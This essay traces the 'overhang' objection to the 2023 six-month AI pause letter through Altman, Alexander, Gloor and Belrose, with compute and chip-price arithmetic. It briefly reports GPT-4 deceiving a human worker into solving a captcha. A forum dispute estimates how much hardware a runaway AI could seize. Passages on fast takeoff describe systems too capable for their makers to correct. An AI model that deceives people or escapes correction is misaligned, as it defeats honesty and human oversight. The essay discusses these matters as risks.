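# The overhang objection in the 2023 debates over a six-month AI pause

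## The six-month pause letter and what "overhang" meant

The overhang objection is an argument against halting the training of large AI models. While laboratories are kept from training bigger models, chips can still get cheaper and researchers can still find better methods. The objection holds that when the halt ends, laboratories can make several steps' worth of progress at once, which is more dangerous than making it gradually. The objection became prominent in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. By then "overhang" already had several meanings, and people who agreed that an overhang was bad did not always mean the same thing by it.

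### The letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and write liability rules. The signatories said they did not want a halt to AI development in general.

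The letter did not define "powerful", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Such a threshold would limit the size of a run but not the growth of chips, methods and money, which is what worries the objectors. The institute also conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months. The letter could therefore be read as a request for a short break or as the start of a longer halt, which would give an overhang more time to build.

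The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn reported on it on 29 March, 27,565 on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute's staff had consulted on the text, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute's list of prominent names includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute had a working system for verifying signatures.

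The letter's first critics raised objections other than overhang. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, wrote on Twitter that a moratorium was a terrible idea and that only governments could enforce one. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thought the letter added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from present harms. The overhang objection appealed instead to people who took the catastrophic risks seriously and feared that a pause would make those risks worse.

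No laboratory paused in response. In September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023), in which its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies were still rushing to build more powerful systems and would not say when or how they might slow down. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, added that no new laws had passed. Because nobody could observe what happens when such a pause ends, both the objection and the replies to it remained forecasts.

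### Training runs, compute and takeoff

A language model such as GPT-4 is, at bottom, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In a training run the laboratory's chips pass text through the model, measure how badly it predicts the next fragment of a word (a token), and adjust the parameters so that the error shrinks. They repeat this over a vast quantity of text, for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, which engineers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations:

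training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A hypothetical laboratory with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The laboratory could raise that total by buying more chips, running them for longer or replacing them with faster ones. Better training methods would instead produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

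More compute lets a laboratory train a model with more parameters on more text, and researchers had found well before 2023 that prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. Each further reduction in error takes a multiple of the compute used before, which is why people in this debate talk of tenfold increases and rarely of a few thousand extra chips. But researchers could not predict from this trend which new abilities a larger model would have. The letter's signatories had this in mind when they complained of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

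Takeoff is the field's term for the rise of AI systems from around human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by speed in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In arguments about a pause, "fast takeoff" usually has a looser meaning, a rapid and discontinuous rise in capabilities that leaves little time to find and correct faults, whether or not the systems have reached human level. Speed matters because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. If capabilities rise gradually, people first meet each kind of failure in a system too weak to do great damage, but if capabilities jump, they may first meet it in a system strong enough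 to do so.

### The missing algorithm

"Overhang" entered the vocabulary of AI debates through an argument about software. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk he and Carl Shulman had given the day before. If the hard part of building human-level AI is the algorithm, and the necessary insights come slowly however many people look for them, chips will keep improving during the search. By the time somebody has the last insight, the world will have far more computing power than one such AI needs, so its builders can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as any project can afford, leaving little for copies, and later progress can go no faster than the supply of chips grows. The argument therefore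 implies that AI would bring more abrupt change if it arrived late than if it arrived early.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described the same idea to general readers as "computing overhang". If the algorithms are very hard to develop, cheap computing power accumulates in the meantime, and the first AIs could spread across it until they outnumber humans. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, emphasizes that new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The entry also refers to a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

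For these writers, the overhang was a reason to worry about fast progress in chips, but in 2023 people turned it into an argument against slowing down training. Bostrom counted it as a reason to regret fast hardware progress because, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* reports, it would leave people less opportunity to respond during the transition. Sandberg even raised the idea of slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, though he doubted that anyone would want to. The mechanism is similar in both versions, since chips run ahead of the AI that uses them, but the cause is different. In the older version nobody knows how to build the system, whereas a laboratory under a pause knows how to train a larger model but lacks permission.

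That difference weakens one early doubt. A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's fourth chapter found it surprising that a project would reach human-level AI while cheap hardware lay unused, because a project that could improve its system by buying more chips would already have bought them. This is a fair point against the older story, but it has much less force against the pause version, where a rule keeps the chips idle.

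### Many copies of a finished model

*Hardware overhang* (2018), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them does. Many people later borrowed this definition. It covers Sandberg's case, but also an overhang that arises without any wait for an algorithm, simply because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

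By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and running the finished model takes about two. The imaginary laboratory's run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore train a model of half a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens. Over the next 90 days, the same chips could produce about thirty trillion tokens, or nearly four million a second. If each copy of the model needs ten tokens a second, they could run close to 400,000 copies at once. Real chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true number would be lower but still very large. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates that a future language-model-like system that matched human abilities could run as millions of copies.

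If this is right, Sandberg's comforting case mostly no longer holds. He expected an early AI to need nearly all the available hardware just to run. With current models, training uses up the hardware, and the chips are free once it ends. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same observation to argue against hurrying.

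It is hard to base an objection to a pause on this meaning alone. Every large training run leaves spare capacity for running copies of the model, whether or not a pause came before it. Better chips after a pause would make the copies cheaper to run, but that is a difference of degree.

### Room for a larger run

Most people in the pause debate used "overhang" in yet another sense. On 1 March 2023, three weeks before the date on the letter, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance, published *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post asking people to stop using the term or to define it each time. He reported that researchers were using it in several ways and that some friends he asked gave different definitions of "hardware overhang". The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because one could train such an AI on very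 little hardware with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement has no content until somebody specifies how good the methods are. Forecasters, he argued, need to know how much hardware laboratories are using and how much one of them could use if it wanted. If the field had to settle on one meaning, he preferred to define overhang as the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

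Comments from Stein-Perlman's readers support his complaint. One reader listed seven things he used the term for, including the chance of a breakthrough by "a couple hackers in a garage" and the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running. Another defended a version of the meaning that Stein-Perlman had rejected. This reader argued that it was worth asking whether the field is one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI on a much smaller budget than today's largest runs, even if nobody can quantify this precisely. The same reader proposed two terms, one for overhangs before human-level AI and one for overhangs after it, but then had to guess which one Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meant by "overhang".

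In September 2023, Stein-Perlman repeated the warning to readers of an Effective Altruism Forum debate about a pause. He said that "overhang" by then most often meant how much labs could quickly scale up their largest training run, especially as a result of a ban on large runs ending. He also asked readers to be careful with "pause", which in that debate would usually mean a policy that stopped training runs above a certain amount of compute.

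### A laboratory that could train ten times larger

The meanings differ when applied to a single case. Suppose the imaginary laboratory has finished its run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has the money and chips for a run ten times larger, but has not started it.

In Stein-Perlman's sense there is an overhang, and one can write it as a ratio:

overhang = largest run a laboratory could quickly start ÷ largest run so far

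Here the ratio is ten. The word "quickly" matters because a laboratory that can afford the larger run but must wait two years for a data centre has a smaller overhang than its funds alone would imply.

If "overhang" means hardware waiting for a missing algorithm, whether the laboratory has one depends on facts that the case leaves open. If the larger run would produce only a somewhat better chatbot, the laboratory has no stock of hardware waiting for an advanced AI. If the run would produce human-level AI by known methods, no algorithm is missing, but the reader who wanted two terms would still count this as an overhang because only the decision to spend is missing.

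The untrained model has no copies. Once the laboratory has trained it on ten times as many chips over the same 90 days, with the growth split evenly between parameters and text, the rule of thumb gives about 1.2 million copies, compared with nearly 400,000 for the earlier model. A laboratory that had already trained the largest model it could afford would have no room to scale up, but it could still run a great many copies.

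The tenfold gap in this example also exists without any pause, because laboratories prepare data, test methods on small models and study the last system before they commit money to the largest run they can afford. During a pause, the largest run so far stays the same size while better chips and larger budgets increase the size of the run laboratories could afford. Only this increase in the gap is an argument against a pause. Even a large gap is a difference in compute, not capability, so an objector who predicts a fast takeoff must also show that laboratories would close the gap in one step and that the resulting model would be abruptly more capable than the last.

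## How the objection was first raised, February to August 2023

OpenAI made the overhang argument in public a month before anyone asked it to pause. On 24 February 2023 its chief executive published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), a statement of the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The statement mentioned overhang in only half a sentence, as a reason for wanting AGI early, but critics singled it out immediately.

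### Altman's safest quadrant

Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

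He did not explain the mechanism, but it presumably resembles Sandberg's from 2010, in which an early AGI would use most of the chips a laboratory could afford, while a later one would leave plenty for scaling up immediately. By this reasoning, delay now shortens the dangerous period later, when researchers could study real systems and society could adapt.

In the same statement, Altman also expected that laboratories would have to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures", and he wrote that at some point the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models. The pause letter quoted this last remark and added: "We agree. That point is now." The two sides therefore disagreed partly about timing, and overhang was a reason for slowing down later.

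Readers debated the half-sentence on LessWrong, under a copy of the statement titled *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. One thought the opposite of Altman's claim was true, because laboratories could still increase their use of compute over the next few years. If AGI came very soon, they would be far below their limits and could scale it up immediately. Another reader defended Altman, arguing that if everyone put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and better algorithms would make it still easier for small projects to build something dangerous.

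The doubter accepted that this made sense but thought the wording confused two cases. AGI may be ten years away because researchers work on it for ten years and find it hard, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Only the second case resembles a pause. Altman compared short timelines with long ones, and that comparison alone does not show what happens when people stop on purpose.

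A better defence came from a comment by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had reviewed a draft of Altman's statement. The doubter quoted it as the best case for the view. Christiano reasoned that a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth more than a year now, because people invest more in safety as the risk becomes immediate and because research on more advanced systems is more useful. Going faster now is then worthwhile if

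years gained later × value of a later year > years lost now × value of a year now

Christiano's figures were one year lost now and half a year regained later, with later years worth twice as much, so the loss and gain were equal. Anyone who uses overhang to argue for speed has to estimate both how much time is regained and how much more that time is worth, and Altman estimated neither. Christiano no longer thought the calculation favoured speed. He guessed that the world would have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, ten years earlier, but that further progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time GPT-3 appeared.

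Other readers focused on Altman's motives. One would not have been surprised if the reasoning were a "post-hoc rationalization of the thing Sam wanted to do anyway", but also found the idea "not completely crazy" and called it the biggest crux in the statement. This reader argued that a laboratory that believed early AGI would help coordination should be working hard at coordination, and thought OpenAI had instead intensified the race by releasing ChatGPT. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had reported postponing GPT-4's release to reduce acceleration, which would be odd if its strategy were to shorten timelines. Garrison Lovely again raised the charge of convenience in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, when Altman set out to expand the supply of AI chips. These criticisms do not show that the argument is wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on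 OpenAI's word for it.

### The argument as Scott Alexander rebuilt it

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, tried to supply the reasoning that OpenAI had left out. Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI safety community, had not asked the company and said he was guessing. He started from the complaint that AI companies "burn timeline", because even a harmless chatbot brings dangerous AI closer and leaves alignment researchers less time. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but on those dates the researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

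The Compute Argument, as he called it, is about the interval between AIs somewhat smarter than people, which he labelled IQ 200, and much smarter ones, which he labelled IQ 1000. Researchers could learn a lot from an IQ 200 system and might even get it to help them, so they should want this interval to be as long as possible. If people do a lot of AI research now, they will find most of the easy improvements in algorithms. After that, progress will depend on compute, which grows conspicuously and slowly, because someone who has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set. If people do little research now, the easy improvements will still be there when the IQ 200 system arrives. It could find them itself and reach IQ 1000 on the same hardware before anybody noticed.

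Altman mentioned only compute, whereas in Alexander's version the danger comes from improvements that nobody has yet found, and cheap chips hardly matter. The pause letter's signatories wanted to stop only the largest training runs, and researchers could have kept looking for better algorithms using smaller models. So Alexander's version would count against the letter only if the missing improvements could not be found without training something larger than GPT-4.

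Alexander also reconstructed two arguments unrelated to chips. One was that responsible laboratories should keep their lead and use it just before dangerous AI appears. The other was that an early, frightening but limited accident would give the world longer to react. All three arguments involve giving up a lot of time now for a little more time later, and he was sceptical of them all. He argued that OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months, so its research had advanced the whole field. The alignment researchers he had spoken to said they already had enough work to do on existing models. One of them thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. He also argued that the plan would work only if companies that were racing now became cautious at the right moment.

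He also pointed out that Altman's praise of gradual change does not support moving at full speed. Somebody who wanted society to adapt step by step would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. I think this is his most damaging point, because it requires no assumption about how fast chips improve. Even if overhang is a real danger, it does not justify the pace OpenAI had chosen.

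### The first weeks after the letter

When the Future of Life Institute's letter appeared in March, overhang was a minor theme even among people who knew the argument. In the LessWrong discussion of the letter, some readers worried that OpenAI would lose six months of its lead and end up level with less careful competitors. Others distrusted governments, doubted that anybody could hold China or Russia to a pause, or refused to sign because they did not believe any protocol could make future AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

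One participant in that discussion came close to the objection without using the word "overhang". They thought progress towards AGI depended mostly on research at the time and would depend on scale only later. In their view, if laboratories could not train larger models, they would put more effort into getting better results from the compute they were allowed, so a moratorium would speed up the more dangerous activity. This harm would occur even under a permanent moratorium, whereas the overhang objection is about what happens when large training runs resume.

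The term "hardware overhang" came up in the thread, but in a dispute that had little to do with a pause. The participants disagreed about how many of the world's chips a runaway AI could take over. One side put the total at about a million times the compute used to train GPT-4. The other assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 25,000 processors, estimated from Nvidia's annual sales that about a million suitable ones existed, and arrived at a factor of 40.

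The clearest statement of the objection from these weeks is in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Mowshowitz welcomed the letter and sorted the arguments against it into reasonable and unreasonable ones. He counted as reasonable the risk that a pause would create a hardware overhang and sudden progress "more than it would slow the long term path of progress", especially if somebody went straight from no large training runs to a very large one. He thought this deserved attention for longer pauses but hardly applied to a six-month one.

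This was because, in his view, OpenAI, Google and the others could use the six months to go on collecting data, refining their methods and building products on existing models. A laboratory would use its chips for other work in the meantime, then train GPT-5 half a year late but with almost half a year of extra progress in it, making it more like a "GPT-5.2". The result would be a small overhang. Mowshowitz accepted that the pause would therefore delay very little, and he valued it almost entirely as practice in coordination.

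Replying to a critique by Matthew Barnett, who had doubts about the letter, he conceded that the concern was real if laboratories paused "for a lot longer" and then someone resumed. He had no solution and said only that the alternative was still a race at full speed. The objection was thus strongest against a longer pause, which the letter's text allowed ("at least 6 months") but few people expected.

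Participants in the debate also disagreed about how much longer a pause might last. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the signatories why they had chosen six months and how they would ever know it was safe to resume. He thought that followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a far more drastic halt, at least had a consistent answer, which was that people could resume once they understood AI deeply enough to explain mathematically why it would do nothing bad. A pause on those terms could last for decades, and chips would improve throughout. Signatories who had no such condition in mind left open how long the pause would last, and therefore how large any overhang would be.

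### The public argument

The best-known critics attacked the letter on other grounds. Andrew Ng thought, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that laboratories already took safety seriously and that regulators should ask for transparency and audits. The economist Tyler Cowen warned that regulation seldom works as planned, that China would gain, and that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, first became involved because someone had put his name on the letter without his consent.

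Researchers whose work the letter cited were among its harshest critics, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They included Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an influential paper on the costs and biases of language models. In a joint response on 31 March, they objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" and said they were concerned about worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom the letter also cited, said that AI could worsen existential risks such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

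These critics could not have used the overhang objection, because it assumes that ever larger models are coming and that the open question is how to space them out. The "Stochastic Parrots" group rejected the idea of a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run". Cowen's worries about government and Ng's confidence in the laboratories did not depend on overhang either. Between March and August 2023, the objection seems to have stayed almost entirely within OpenAI and the AI safety community. General readers could find it in Altman's statement, but the critics who drew press attention made different arguments.

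Interviewers who spoke to 37 of the letter's expert signatories found that many had neither expected nor advocated an actual pause, and that many were not mainly concerned about existential risk. They hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to get policymakers moving and to correct the public's idea of the technology. All of them thought companies were deploying advanced systems too fast, and they had no clear plan for what should come next. The risk of a jump in capabilities after six months was irrelevant to people who signed for these reasons. It mattered more to those who hoped the letter would lead to a long halt, and they were the ones who debated it.

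### OpenAI's second statement

In May 2023 OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", which proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects and raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast capabilities grow each year. But it also argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be difficult and surprisingly risky, since building it gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying.

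One reader found it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI meant to keep improving capabilities as fast as it could, and complained that the company had withheld its reasons. Another reader tried to supply them, while admitting that OpenAI's logic was self-serving. This reader argued that if AGI is possible through language models and nobody discovers this for another five years, there will be so much spare compute that the first attempt might succeed outright, with no public discussion and little work on alignment. The same reader thought language models were easier to align than other kinds of AI, so holding them back could let something worse overtake them.

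The critic answered that the step from "overhang" to disaster was flimsy. In the critic's view, people who make the argument justify scaling up by imagining a reckless competitor who will do so later, while their own work increases the danger. Laboratories were learning how to connect the chips, prepare the data and design models that could absorb huge amounts of compute, and chipmakers had begun to design hardware for such models. This work was removing obstacles to a sudden jump. The critic suggested that somebody who really feared such a jump would publish less and devote far more of the company to alignment.

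The defender's reply narrowed the argument considerably. If a single laboratory stepped aside, the defender argued, another that was nearly as competent would use the spare compute a little later, and the world would gain almost nothing. Regulation that slowed everyone would be a separate matter. The signatories had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", so the defence of OpenAI did not directly address their proposal. The defender also doubted that such a pause was feasible, and thought that getting everyone to pass up the opportunity would be even harder than solving alignment. That may be right, but it is a reason to doubt that a pause would happen, rather than an objection to its effects.

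### Gloor's two phases

The most careful treatment of the objection before the autumn came from someone who rejected its conclusion. Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, took up the claim that larger training runs now could lead to a slower takeoff later, and asked when it would be true. His answer turns on why training runs grow:

training compute = money spent on the run × operations per dollar

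During what Gloor called the ramp-up phase, laboratories become willing to spend more, and each dollar buys more computation. Eventually the leading laboratory reaches the most it is willing to spend, and training is "ramped up". After that, training runs can grow only as fast as price-performance improves, or slightly faster as the world economy grows.

Faster progress now can slow the takeoff only if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up. Suppose, for example, that the largest training run today costs $100 million, no laboratory will ever pay more than $10 billion for one, and algorithms stay the same.

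If transformative AI needs ten times today's compute, a laboratory can train it for $1 billion and could pay for a run ten times larger immediately afterwards. If everybody had paused until chips cost half as much, the first such system would cost $500 million and the next run could be twenty times larger. Either way, the laboratory could scale up sharply, so racing ahead brings the takeoff forward but otherwise changes it little.

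Now suppose that transformative AI needs a thousand times today's compute. At today's prices that would cost $100 billion, which nobody will pay. Laboratories will reach their spending limit at a hundred times today's compute and then wait for chips to become ten times cheaper. When they train the system, they will have no money in reserve for a much larger one, so the takeoff will be slower. But if a long pause lasted until chips were twenty times cheaper, laboratories could go from today's level past the threshold in one burst of spending. After a short pause, they would still reach their limit first and have to wait.

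Gloor argued that an opponent of compute limits has two options. One is to be confident that transformative AI will not arrive during the ramp-up. He thought nobody could justify that much confidence in 2023, when some researchers saw a significant chance that a few changes to GPT-4's design and a few more tenfold increases in compute would be enough to produce it. The other is to admit that racing makes things worse if transformative AI comes soon, but claim that the benefit if it comes late outweighs that harm.

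Gloor replied to the second option that slowing down too late is irrecoverable, whereas slowing down too early might be fine. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, he reasoned, a company that evades the limits cannot yet build anything that threatens humanity. I find this the weakest part of the note, because it deals with cheating, while the objector's main worry about an early slowdown is the unused compute that builds up while everybody obeys. Gloor would need to add that the limits could end gradually. He did mention that some restrictions could follow a moving line and that a panel of experts could authorise particular large runs.

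He also considered the view that laboratories should save their slowdown for "crunch time", the period shortly before dangerous AI when alignment research would be most valuable. He thought this period might already have begun, because GPT-4 had deceived a human worker into solving a captcha, a test meant to block automated programs, and policymakers had become receptive since ChatGPT. Even if crunch time was still to come, he argued, nobody could make it last indefinitely, because algorithms would keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute. The only way to gain more time was to start slowing down somewhat before the danger was obvious.

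Objectors to a pause point out that methods keep improving while large training runs are on hold, and they infer that it is better to wait before pausing. Gloor saw the same fact as a reason to start early. He wanted limits on training compute "almost as soon as possible", with a short delay only if it would produce much better rules.

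## Nora Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Altman had mentioned overhang in half a sentence, and Gloor had examined the idea mainly to reject it. In September 2023, Nora Belrose defended it with numbers in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited money and time. Belrose led work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

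### The debate on the forum

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, announced the debate on 8 September. In his introduction to the series, *AI Pause Debate Week*, he named as a loose model Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited writers respond to one another's essays. West thought the Future of Life Institute's letter was unlikely to bring about a pause but had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He asked a group of participants to discuss the value of advocating for a pause, which is a separate question from whether a pause would be good in principle, because a campaign for one could produce something worse.

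The forum's index, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, shows that three essays opened the debate on 16 September, all within twenty minutes. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models, while Belrose opposed a pause. Over the next nine days, Zach Stein-Perlman, Rob Bensinger, Matthew Barnett, Holly Elmore, Quintin Pope and others contributed essays. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for pausing only under certain conditions.

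Scott Alexander, who summed up the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found that most participants had posted a manifesto and then seldom responded to the others. The exception was the discussion of more than 160 comments under Belrose's essay, where people tested her version of the objection.

### The argument in six premises

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, predicted that a pause would do harm in three ways. Alignment research would get worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Work on capabilities would move underground or to countries with looser rules. And a fast takeoff would become more likely. The overhang objection is her argument for the prediction about takeoff. She did not set it out step by step, but it needs at least these premises:

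1. A pause on training would leave chip development running.
2. The price-performance of chips would keep doubling every 2.5 years.
3. Governments would lift the pause quickly.
4. Laboratories would use the better chips for training at once.
5. Their new models would be abruptly more capable than the last ones before the pause.
6. The jump would do more harm than the extra time would do good.

If all six are true, a pause increases the risk of catastrophe.

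Belrose pointed out that neither the letter nor the main proposal of PauseAI, a campaign group, would stop hardware research. She thought banning such research would be much harder politically, because the graphics processing units (GPUs) that laboratories use for AI are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computing.

She added that existing models would get stronger during the pause. A language model gives better answers when it can make several attempts, compare them and check its work, and cheaper chips make this more affordable. Stein-Perlman agreed, but replied under Belrose's essay that this would probably not create much of an overhang, because people who run existing models can use better chips as they arrive, so that part of progress would stay gradual. Only training, which the rule would hold back, could leap forward when the rule ended.

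Belrose accepted that the size of the overhang depends on how fast governments lift the pause, but she doubted that they would follow a careful schedule. She expected the question to become a culture-war issue and countries outside the pause to start catching up, which would put governments under pressure to end it quickly. She argued that even a phased end would not remove the problem entirely, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. This is correct if the legal limit eventually returns to the level hardware would have reached without a pause, since the limit must then grow faster than the trend for a while. Manheim objected that nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove all limits.

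Belrose said very little about how better chips would cause a jump in capabilities. She described the improvements becoming available all at once, followed by a "rapid and fairly discontinuous increase". But she also argued in the essay that fast takeoff is unlikely by default because the returns to training compute diminish sharply. If so, a sudden increase in compute should also add less capability than its size suggests.

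### Sixteenfold in ten years, 15% in six months

Belrose's rate matches an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI. Its researchers compared 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. The growth over a pause is then

growth in price-performance = 2^(length of pause in years ÷ 2.5)

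Four doublings in ten years give a 16-fold increase, and eight in twenty years give a 256-fold increase. Belrose described this as AI systems getting at least 16 or 256 times faster. For training, it means that a fixed budget buys 16 or 256 times as much computation. A training run that costs $100 million when the pause begins would cost $6.25 million after ten years and about $390,000 after twenty.

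The results depend heavily on which chips one counts. For GPUs typically used in machine learning research, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years, or a factor of about 28 over ten years. For the best GPUs available at any given time, it was 2.95 years, or a factor of only about 10. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives a much faster rate for the peak performance of the company's recent chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises it for mixing calculations of different numerical precision, which makes progress look nearly twice as large.

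Belrose did not apply her rate to the six months that the letter asked for. Half a year is a fifth of a doubling period, and 2^0.2 is about 1.15, so price-performance would improve by about 15%, and the laboratory with $100 million could train a model with 15% more compute. With the other two doubling times, the gain is between 12% and 18%. It is hard to see how a gain of that size could cause a fast takeoff. At Belrose's rate, chips take more than eight years to become ten times cheaper.

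Training compute for the largest models has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it grows by a factor of five a year, which is about 2.2 (the square root of five) over six months. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year since 2020, so the six-month factor could be between 2.0 and 2.4. The 15% and the 2.2 come from compounding Belrose's and Epoch AI's annual rates over half a year; neither source published these six-month figures.

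The two figures differ because laboratories also run their chips for longer and buy more of them. The time that laboratories spend training their leading models has increased by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates, or about 1.18 times in six months. If one takes out the contributions of cheaper chips and longer runs, a factor of about 1.65 remains:

1.15 (cheaper chips) × 1.18 (longer runs) × 1.65 (everything else) ≈ 2.2

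The last factor is mostly money spent on more chips. The split is rough, because the rates come from different periods and different sets of hardware, but it shows what an objector has to establish. After a pause, laboratories could benefit from cheaper chips as soon as they bought them. They could also plan a longer training run immediately, but they would have to wait longer for the finished model, so growth from longer runs cannot cause a jump on the day the pause ends.

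It is uncertain how much money laboratories would have for chips during a pause. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole because their revenue and funding grew so fast. If customers kept paying for existing models during a pause and investors expected it to end soon, laboratories could keep ordering chips and have most of them installed by the last day. If income depended on releasing better models, budgets would grow more slowly, and some of the growth in computing power would be lost rather than postponed. An overhang after six months could therefore be as small as 15% or, if laboratories recovered all of that growth, as large as 2.2 times.

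Belrose counted only cheaper chips, so she understated how much overhang a short pause might create, but a larger estimate would require an argument about budgets and data centres that she did not make. Her own figures become large only after a decade or two. The pause she thought realistic would end sooner, because some countries would refuse to take part, keep improving their models and force the others to resume. A twenty-year pause would need almost everybody's compliance, which she considered highly unlikely. Her arithmetic therefore produces a large overhang only under conditions in which she did not expect the pause to end hastily.

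### Feedback from successive models

Even a large jump is a reason against pausing only if it does more harm than the extra time does good. Belrose argued that it would, because nobody gets complicated things right at the first attempt. Engineers build a version, watch it fail, correct it and try again, and she thought that alignment depends on the same feedback. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can see what has gone wrong and use well-tested older models to help align the new one. After a jump, the new system may be far smarter than its makers and all their trusted models together, so they may be unable to intervene. She attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such cases and thought that even a moderately discontinuous path was significantly more dangerous than a smooth one.

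The same view of research led her to expect little from a pause. Researchers would be stuck with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". As evidence, she described the years before GPT-3 as an earlier "pause", when people who worried about alignment had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading centre for this work, had since admitted failure, and that some ideas from that time still misled people. She feared another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become entrenched because no experiment could refute them.

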